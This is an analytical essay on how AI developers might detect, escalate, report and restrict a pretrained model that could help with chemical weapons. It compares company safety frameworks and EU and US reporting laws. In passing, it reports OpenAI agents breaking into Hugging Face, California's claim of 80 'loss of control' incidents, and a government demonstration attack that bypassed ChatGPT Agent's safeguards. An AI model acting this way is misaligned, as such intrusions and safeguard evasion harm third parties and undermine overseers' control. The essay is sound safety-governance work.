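COVID-19 has killed at least seven million people. The 1988 attack on Halabja, Iraq, often described as the deadliest chemical attack on civilians, killed up to about 5,000. A chemical doesn't reproduce and spread as a virus does, so the number of casualties depends on how much the attacker can make and deliver. Very few chemical weapons could plausibly meet Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, however original the chemistry.

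The threshold for known weapons is a better fit, but Anthropic doesn't say how many deaths count as catastrophic. Elsewhere in the policy, its examples of "catastrophic risk" are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic presumably means something less extreme in this threshold, because it names chemical weapons and hardly any of them would meet that standard.

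METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers a more usable definition in its template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. It suggests that a catastrophic risk might be one that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. An attack like Halabja would meet that definition. The 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, too few to meet the threshold for deaths, but most people would still want a developer to act on a model that made such an attack easier.

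Whether help with synthesis alone meets a threshold can also depend on the wording. In the main table of its 2025 policy, Anthropic referred to helping people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, but in an appendix to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. Under the appendix's wording, a reliable synthesis route might be enough by itself. Under the main table's wording, which the current policy keeps, a developer could argue that a model that helps only with synthesis falls short of the threshold.

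Relying on that argument would be risky. If the route is the part that a would-be attacker can't manage alone, supplying it may be significant help with the whole project. The table shows how the current policy might apply to some invented findings.

| Finding | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| A science graduate gets significant help to make and deploy a known agent that could kill thousands | Probably met | Not met, because the agent is known |
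| The model gives a reliable route to that agent but no help with deployment | Unclear | Not met, because the agent is known |
| A trained chemist saves months of work on that agent | Unclear, because the threshold concerns people with basic training | Not met, because the agent is known |
| A well-resourced team designs a new chemical agent that could kill thousands | Unclear, because the team is expert | Probably not met, because the harm is far below that of COVID-19 |

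The most worrying gap is help for trained chemists, who may get more out of a pretrained model than beginners would. A developer could close it with a separate chemical threshold that covers skilled users, specifies a number of deaths, and counts reliable help with synthesis as enough to meet it.

### The thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two relevant levels. A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known chemical or biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if, among other possibilities, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also while it develops a Critical one. A pretrained model that meaningfully helps novices create known chemical threats would therefore be High, and the strictest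 duties would begin only when OpenAI wanted to deploy it.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before a model that reaches the threshold becomes generally available.

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was releasing its Llama models with open weights. Under the framework, Meta stops development if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome and Meta can't reduce the risk. If the model gives significant help but doesn't enable the outcome, Meta doesn't release it.

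| Threshold | User assumed | Harm required | Safeguards | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Basic technical background | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections | Public analysis at release; no stage given for security |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | At least ASL-3 strength, over more uses | Public analysis at release; no stage given for security |
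| OpenAI, High | Novice with basic relevant training | A known threat capable of severe harm | Misuse safeguards and security | Before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Expert, for new threats | A highly dangerous new threat | Safeguards during development too | During development |
| Google DeepMind | Low to medium resources | Additional harm on a severe scale | Weight security and a safety case | Safety case before general release |
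| Meta | Low to moderate skill, for known weapons | A catastrophic outcome | No release, or a halt to development | During development |

The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe documents from 2025, and companies change these documents often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Anyone with a real finding should check the version in force that day.

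An open-weight developer's safeguards may not last after release. Anthropic noted in 2025 that further training can probably remove a model's safeguards quite easily, so it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with public weights to pass the misuse tests that Anthropic set for its own products. The decision to release is therefore effectively the developer's last chance to act on a threshold.

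### Acting when nobody can rule a threshold out

Test results rarely put a model clearly on one side of a threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected there might be a long period when it could neither show that a model was close to the threshold nor rule out the risk.

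Anthropic used this rule for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hadn't established that the model had passed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it activated the ASL-3 protections. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites and carry out tasks. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High. OpenAI's stated concern was biological, so this is an example of how to make such a decision, but it isn't evidence of what the model can do in chemistry.

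The reasoning is easy to write down. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has really passed the threshold, $C$ the cost of protecting it, and $L$ the expected loss from leaving it unprotected if it has passed. Protection is worthwhile when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If the harm would be fifty times as great as the burden of acting to prevent it, a 2% chance of that harm is enough to justify acting. For a pretrained checkpoint, the immediate burden can be as small as moving some files to an isolated system and letting fewer people open them for a few weeks. Canceling a product or retraining the model is a much greater burden, so the developer could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before doing either.

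Pretrained models need this rule more than finished ones do, because weak test results rule out so little.

The rule has a drawback, which Anthropic described in February 2026. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, and slow laboratory trials haven't settled the question.

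This uncertainty was enough to justify Anthropic's own safeguards, but it was a weak reason to ask governments and other companies to act. A developer should therefore record whether it confirmed that a model crossed a threshold or merely failed to rule it out. Either finding may lead to the same restrictions on the checkpoint, but only a confirmed result gives outsiders good evidence of danger.

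### When a rival's model already gives the same help

Suppose a developer confirms that its pretrained model gives dangerous chemical help, then learns that a rival's model does too. The developer could consider the absolute risk, meaning all the danger from its model after safeguards, or the marginal risk, meaning only the danger its model adds to what other models already pose.

The argument for marginal risk is that withholding a model accomplishes little if an attacker can use another one. Withholding it also takes a useful tool away from chemists and doctors. A developer that withholds its model while its rivals release theirs may lose customers to companies with weaker safeguards.

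The argument that withdrawing one model would change nothing becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a serious chemical attack is 1% if no capable model is available and 3% if at least one is. If five developers each offer such a model, each can correctly say that the risk would stay at 3% without its own model while the other four remain available, even though together they have tripled the risk.

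In practice, an additional model usually adds some danger, because safeguards fail at different times and in different ways. If each of five models has an independent 10% chance of having a serious hole in its safeguards, the chance that at least one has a hole is

$$1-(1-0.1)^5 \approx 0.41.$$

With four models, it is about 34%, so the fifth adds nearly seven percentage points. Real failures aren't fully independent, since the same trick often works on several models, but a new model clearly still adds some risk when a rival already exists.

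The marginal argument is particularly weak for a pretrained model, because rivals' public products usually refuse dangerous requests. It is strongest when people can already download an equally capable model with no effective safeguards. Even then, the developer should test that model rather than assume it gives the same help.

Developers weigh marginal risk differently in their frameworks. Meta builds it into the threshold with the word "uniquely", so the same ability could become acceptable once other models have it. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

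In 2025, Anthropic compared a model's help with known weapons to the online resources available in 2023, assuming a user with funding and up to a year to work but no specialised expertise. It chose a fixed year to tell how much risk the current generation of models was creating. In a footnote, Anthropic kept the option of lowering its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into arguing for regulation to the US government.

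### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and its critics

The February 2026 rewrite made competition central to the policy. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, whatever other companies did. It now argues that this could leave the world less safe, because if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

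Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, and the American government had moved towards promoting competitiveness and growth. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its highest safeguard levels easier to meet by redefining them, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

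Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are conditional. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary.

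A model counts as "highly capable" if it passes the threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is met if models could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. Chemical capability is not part of the definition, so a model could pass both chemical thresholds without triggering either promise to delay.

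The conditions may soon matter, because Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met the research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it has observed in current ones. A few days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If Anthropic also had a clear lead, it would have to show that catastrophic risks were contained, and chemical weapons are among the risks in its industry recommendations. A chemical finding could then contribute to a delay, though it couldn't trigger one by itself.

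Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the rewrite abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing costly things the company had done for safety, including aggressively filtering biological content and delaying its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that they were costly. They are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but outsiders can't hold a company to its past choices as they can to a written rule.

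Anthropic has also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This is true but was never really in dispute, since Calvin's complaint is about what Anthropic is required to do.

The research organisation GovAI has a more mixed view. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about a company's constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. GovAI values the new reports, though they still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If every developer makes strong safeguards conditional on its rivals having them, they could all end up with strong safeguards or all with weak ones, and either situation could last.

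Competition seems a fairly weak reason to forgo protections against known chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that it put its ASL-3 protections in place on its own at reasonable cost, and it plans to maintain them whatever its rivals do. Restricting one pretrained checkpoint while chemists examine it should cost less. Competition is a stronger reason where protection would require defences against powerful states, or a pause long enough for competitors to overtake the developer.

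### METR's template for smaller developers

A small company may not be able to afford panels of chemists for every model. METR proposes a two-stage framework in which the developer pays for expensive testing only if cheap tests suggest it might be necessary.

In the first stage, the developer runs inexpensive benchmarks. It can stay in this stage as long as its model remains behind the leading general models of early 2024 (METR's example date), scores well below experts and leading models on tests of hazardous abilities, and has not been specially trained on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the second stage begins immediately. A company building a model specifically for chemistry would therefore start in the second stage.

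The second stage's threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers a model that might enable someone without technical expertise to develop, acquire or deploy a weapon, or might help experts develop one of the most severe kind. Before creating such a model, the developer must have security that would stop most cybercrime groups and insiders from stealing the weights. Before deploying it externally, the developer must also have safeguards robust enough to prevent meaningful help to malicious users.

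This order suits pretrained models. The developer protects the weights before the capability exists, and then has until release to finish the refusals and filters. Under METR's precautionary rule, a developer that can't produce reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks a hazardous ability applies the safeguards anyway, and halts development and deployment if it needs time to put them in place. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the full evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it stops further frontier development until it can.

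The developer must repeat the full evaluation at least every six months, and before effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) reaches four times its level at the last one. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer needs an outside organisation to approve its argument that the next stage of training won't take the model past a threshold for which the developer has no safeguards.

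METR presents the template as a basic example and leaves the scores blank. It warns that the second stage may be inadequate for the companies building the most advanced models. The first stage also has a gap for chemistry, because both example benchmarks for weapons test knowledge of biological laboratory protocols. A general-purpose model could contain a dangerous amount of chemical knowledge and still score low enough to avoid closer examination. A small developer could add the chemistry questions from the WMDP exam.

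## Who is told, who decides, and what the law requires

A tester who finds that a pretrained checkpoint can give synthesis routes for dangerous chemicals usually can't lock the checkpoint, stop the training run or decide to notify a government. The people who can may never have heard of the checkpoint. Developers have published a fair amount about who approves a finished product, but much less about who responds to a tester's report during pretraining.

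The clearest documented example of fast escalation comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then expanded its monitoring. An alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary now pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

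This monitoring is designed to catch misbehaving models, so it probably wouldn't flag a pretrained model completing a chemistry procedure. But the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and a developer could usefully copy that. Nobody can judge a synthesis in half an hour, so a version for chemistry would restrict the checkpoint first and then give chemists several days to show that the alarm was false.

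### From the first report to a written decision

The tester should contact a named person who is on call, or a named deputy, rather than a team, because teams change. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports one such change, and gives a reasonable case for moving biological and cyber work into the teams that build the systems. A central group can end up filing warnings without acting on them, and the people writing its assessments may not work closely with the models. But after such a move, a tester may not know whom to call, and the new recipient may work for the manager whose launch the warning could delay.

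The tester also shouldn't decide alone whether the finding is serious enough to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters" as an example of its lowest risk tier for chemical and biological weapons. That makes sense if the same guidance is easy to find elsewhere, but a tester could take it to mean that a detailed synthesis route isn't worth reporting. Chemists should judge how serious the finding is after the tester has reported it.

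The first message needs only the name of the checkpoint, the location of the stored output and a short description, such as "detailed answer about a toxic chemical, not yet checked". It shouldn't contain the output itself, because a route pasted into a chat channel may reach dozens of phones, a search index and several backups within minutes.

The developer can keep the original answer, along with the prompt and settings, on the isolated system that the chemists use for grading. It then has to look for unintended copies. Test software often writes every answer to a shared log or dashboard. Companies also reuse model outputs as training data, so a forgotten transcript could teach the next model the same chemistry. Investigators should secure one complete copy so that a second team can check it, then delete the others.

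Few people need to read that copy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, the commitment covered all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed it because some information that is important to the risk assessment needs tighter restrictions. An argument about risk can reasonably go to 200 people, but that is far too many for a synthesis route. If each reader independently had a 0.2% chance of leaking it (a made-up figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with ten readers and 33% with 200. Most employees can judge the company's decision from the chemists' grades without seeing the chemical details.

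Under American export rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the company's own office. A lawyer should therefore check the list of readers before the chemists begin.

A second team should review the output without knowing what the first team concluded. The chance of missing a real danger depends heavily on whether either team can escalate a finding alone or both must agree. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of dismissing a real danger, independently of the other. If either team can escalate the finding, the chance that neither does is $0.2^2$, or 4%. If both must agree, the chance that it isn't escalated is $1-0.8^2$, or 36%. Letting either team escalate produces more false alarms. If each team wrongly raises a harmless finding 10% of the time, 19% of harmless findings would go to management, compared with 1% if both had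 to agree. That seems acceptable when the immediate result of escalation is a few days of restricted access.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a formal version of this stage. Staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI can apply the process to a checkpoint during development if it foresees severe harm occurring before release, and the framework includes a fast track for urgent risks. The framework doesn't guarantee that a worrying pretrained checkpoint will go through this process, but the advisory group decides unclear cases about which models the framework covers.

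The process should end in a written decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining, so documentation of chemical risks should start earlier.

A useful record would give the evidence, the decision, any dissent, a review date and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. It would also name the people who judged the evidence and the person who made the decision. Outsiders may eventually read it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Those incidents aren't about chemistry, but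 a developer should still write its record so that a court could follow the reasoning without reading the hazardous text.

### Who can overrule whom

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors.

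If Anthropic relies largely on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, not just be informed. This extra check is sensible because every competitor could make the same argument.

These rules cover Risk Reports, and a pretrained model that is dangerous only because of its chemistry capabilities doesn't have to appear in one. For such a model, the officer's separate duty to approve relevant development decisions is probably more important. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. A developer adopting this arrangement should add a rule that either can order a pause and both must agree to end it.

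OpenAI gives its chief executive more explicit control. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI specifies that the group can't "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so it could replace members who kept recommending delays when their terms ended.

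The board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course. In an earlier account of its commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a major release until its safety concerns were resolved. The committee can use this power to overrule the chief executive only if someone tells it about the problem, and a pretrained checkpoint may be months from any release.

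OpenAI added reviews at earlier stages in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, wording that leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion. A pretrained checkpoint could also stay in the research stage for a long time, and the review required to leave that stage would not limit who can open it in the meantime.

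The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a response plan when a model reaches an early warning level. It names several bodies that might approve the plan, including the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, but doesn't specify which of them prevails if they disagree or whether the chief executive can overrule them.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
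|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve if the case rests largely on marginal risk. Otherwise they are informed |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | One or more internal councils | Not specified |

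All three arrangements suit a planned product decision better than a sudden discovery at night. For the first few days, it is probably best to let a fairly junior duty officer restrict a checkpoint immediately and to require senior approval to lift the restriction, since restricting it by mistake does little harm.

### Whether the law reaches a model that nobody has released

The main European, Californian and New York incident-reporting rules mostly cover harm, theft or loss of control. None clearly requires a developer to report a dangerous chemical capability just because testers found it, though some other duties begin before release.

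The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due during pretraining. Because the notice concerns the amount of computing, a developer could complete it without mentioning chemistry.

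The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life starts with its main pretraining run, and the developer has duties to assess and reduce risk from then on. The most likely reading is that a developer has duties during pretraining if it intends to sell the model in the EU, and few or none if the model never reaches the market. A developer that cancels a launch because of a chemical finding should ask a lawyer before assuming that its duties have ended.

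The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, and it lists chemical weapons among the risks to assess. Companies that sign it send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They must also report serious incidents. The initial report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights. A company wouldn't have to file an incident report just because it found that its model can give synthesis routes, but it might have to if the weights were stolen.

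California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, whether or not they have released it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Such a risk can arise from a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical weapon. An attack like the one on the Tokyo subway might qualify, because serious injuries count as well as deaths. The law excludes information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, which gives the developer another reason to keep a record of its comparison with public sources.

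A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers only harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, unauthorised access to or theft of the weights that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It doesn't cover a chemist finding, in tests on an isolated computer, that a model gives synthesis routes for dangerous chemicals, or the theft of such a model unless the theft causes death or injury.

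Another Californian duty comes closer to covering such a finding. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they have given the office in writing. If employees use the pretrained model, an assessment of its chemistry capabilities arguably belongs in that summary. These developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that can delay disclosing a finding would still risk breaking the law by denying it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed's summary of the law.

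New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version follows California's approach fairly closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act doesn't appear to make a capability finding reportable by itself. A developer with a connection to Illinois should ask its lawyers whether that state's SB 315 imposes any duties before release and whether a test result alone can trigger them.

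| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Passing $10^{25}$ operations, or learning that the model will | Two weeks | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, including theft of weights | Two to fifteen days, five for theft | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| California SB 53, incidents | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice |
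| California SB 53, internal use | The regular schedule | Usually every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how a company can read these laws narrowly. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Its risk process applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases involving a model that gets around oversight. It would usually not cover an unreleased model that can give synthesis routes for dangerous chemicals, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could still apply.

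OpenAI also says that when an employee raises a possible safety incident, staff assess its severity, response teams investigate and contain it, and the company then works out whether it must report the incident to anyone outside. A developer with a 24-hour reporting deadline should involve a lawyer at the start, because the investigation could easily take longer than 24 hours.

The lawyer will need to know which company in the group is responsible. At OpenAI, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European Code and has its own board to oversee the risk, so a finding made in California may have to go to directors in Ireland.

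### When staff disagree with the decision

Suppose the chief executive decides that the finding isn't serious and the tester disagrees. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name, and at least one of the executives who can receive a report doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports and prompt notice when Anthropic substantiates one that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded version of the procedure, which also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

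At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern about a breach of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company is applying it. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. A tester who has heard only that management "looked into it" can therefore request this summary.

Both companies' procedures mainly concern whether someone broke the rules, but a tester may think a decision was dangerous even if everyone followed the policy. A developer should therefore let any chemist or tester who worked on a finding send a short written dissent directly to a board member without having to allege a breach.

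California's law can protect employees in this kind of disagreement. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

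The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include the tester but might not include an engineer on another team. It also doesn't list journalists among the protected recipients. New York's general whistleblower law covers a wider range of workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

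The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. Organisations have seven days to acknowledge a report made through their internal channels. But the report has to concern a breach, so someone worried about a dangerous model that its developer is handling lawfully may have less protection in the EU than in California.

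None of this gives an employee a good reason to take the transcript home. An employee who reports to an authority can identify the checkpoint, describe the chemists' grades and explain where the evidence is. Investigators can then ask the company for the file.

### Telling governments and other developers

The law probably won't require a report, so the developer has to decide whether to make one voluntarily. The obvious recipients are CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Governments have chemists with security clearances and laboratories that can lawfully handle substances a software company can't. Governments may also know whether the model's answer contains something that isn't already public, which a company can only partly check by searching.

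According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), OpenAI voluntarily worked with both institutes on security testing and on joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built a demonstration attack that bypassed its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is evidence that a government tester can find flaws a company missed, but neither the security testing nor the biological misuse testing involved chemistry.

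A developer could also involve outside assessors. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal resources that can include checkpoints and training data. The work ITPro describes is about whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether monitoring works, so a developer shouldn't assume that assessors who already have access are looking at chemical risks or employ chemists.

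Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that it aims to inform appropriate government authorities if a model reaches one of its critical levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company therefore judges both the risk and how well it has reduced that risk. A simpler rule would be for the company to tell its home government's institute once two independent chemists have confirmed that the model's answer is correct and gives real help, even if the company believes its security is good.

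Rival developers also need a warning. If the model learned the chemistry from widely available text, they have probably trained on much of the same material and may have the same problem without knowing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an agreement in 2025 under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities. A company can recommend a test through a channel like this without discussing prices or launch dates, which could raise competition-law problems.

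### Warning people without spreading the chemistry

A warning needs enough detail for people to believe it and act on it, but too much detail can turn it into a set of instructions. In software security, a partial solution is to tell the company privately, wait for a fix and then publish. This worked for the flaws in ChatGPT Agent because a description of a fixed flaw is of limited use to an attacker. But a synthesis route that has spread will still work after the model is changed.

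Public warnings about cyber risks can therefore be more open. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). People who defend computer systems can use such a notice to speed up repairs. Hospitals and chemical suppliers can do much less with a public notice about chemistry unless it names the substance, which may show an attacker where to look. The notice also reveals that the weights are worth stealing. The developer should usually tell the government first, and can wait to notify the public until it has secured every copy of the weights.

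The safest format is a short report that can travel and a sealed file that can't. The report should include:

- the checkpoint, its stage of training, and who has had access to it
- the broad kind of help involved, such as producing a known chemical agent
- how many attempts the testers made, and what share the chemists graded as correct and feasible
- how the answers compared with public sources and with existing models
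- whether the developer has confirmed the danger or only failed to rule it out
- what the developer has done so far, and what it wants the recipient to do

It should leave out the prompts and outputs, and usually the name of the substance. It should also leave out the chemists' list of the model's mistakes, because anyone who had the flawed answer could use the list to correct the route. The same caution applies to naming the documents the model seems to have learned the chemistry from.

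A recipient with a real need for the details can read the sealed file at the developer's secure site or receive it through a government-approved channel. Sending the file abroad can raise the same export questions as showing it to a foreign chemist. A confidential submission may also be shared more widely than the sender expects. For example, California exempts the reports it receives under SB 53 from public records requests, but officials can pass them to other parts of government.

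Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers make this separation particularly important. Anthropic can remove material from a public Risk Report to protect public safety, and it discloses that it has done so. But the reviewers receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Sensitivity and the risk of a leak aren't grounds for withholding more. A developer with a similar rule should keep the synthesis out of the Risk Report from the first draft and refer to the sealed file by number.

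A useful message to another AI company may need only a sentence or two, advising it to have qualified chemists test its pretrained checkpoints for this broad kind of chemical help and not to rely on the aligned version's scores. Its own chemists can work out the rest on their own isolated system, without the first company sending them any chemical details.

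## Restricting access and release while the question is open

Chemists may need weeks to decide whether a pretrained checkpoint gives real help with dangerous chemicals, and other people in the company will want to use it well before they finish. The training team will want to begin alignment training, engineers will want to try the model on their own work, and somebody may already have promised a customer early access. The developer needs a separate rule for each use, because blocking all access would also stop the chemists from finishing their tests.

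### A gate for each use

A gate is a point in development or release that a model may not pass until the developer has met stated conditions. The table lists nine uses of an unresolved checkpoint, from least to most exposed, and the conditions a cautious developer could reasonably set for each.

| Use | Who gains access | Can the developer reverse it? | What should open the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
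| Testing | A few named testers and chemists | Yes, except for what they remember | An isolated system that logs every session |
| Further training | The training team | Mostly, by deleting the new checkpoints | Secure weights, an untouched copy of the original, and written approval for the run |
| Staff use | Potentially every employee and contractor | Partly. Saved answers remain | Chemists find no significant help, or refusals and monitoring hold up against expert attack |
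| Internal agents | Staff, through software that can use tools and copy files | Partly. Copies and completed actions remain | The conditions for staff use, plus restricted tools and a tested way to stop the agents |
| Generating data for other models | Nobody directly, but later models may learn the chemistry | Only by retraining those models | No chemistry in the data, or chemists' checks on it |
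| Outside testers | Vetted specialists | Mostly, if the weights stay with the developer | A specific question, and security at least as strict as for staff |
| Customer fine-tuning | Customers, who can change how a copy behaves | Partly. Saved answers remain | Tests show that a hostile customer's training can't bring out significant help |
| Raw base-model access | Customers, with no refusal training in the way | Partly. Saved answers remain | Chemists find that the pretrained model itself gives no significant help |
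| Open-weight release | Anyone, permanently | No | Chemists find no significant help even after hostile retraining |

Testers need access from the first day, but few need the weights. A chemist can prompt the model through an interface while the weights stay on a machine that only a few engineers can reach. OpenAI now believes that developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. It runs its own models in sandboxes (environments that limit what a program can access) and virtual machines, inside a network boundary that isolates the whole cluster. It relies on these barriers most during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave. A pretrained checkpoint whose risk is still unresolved belongs in the same kind of environment.

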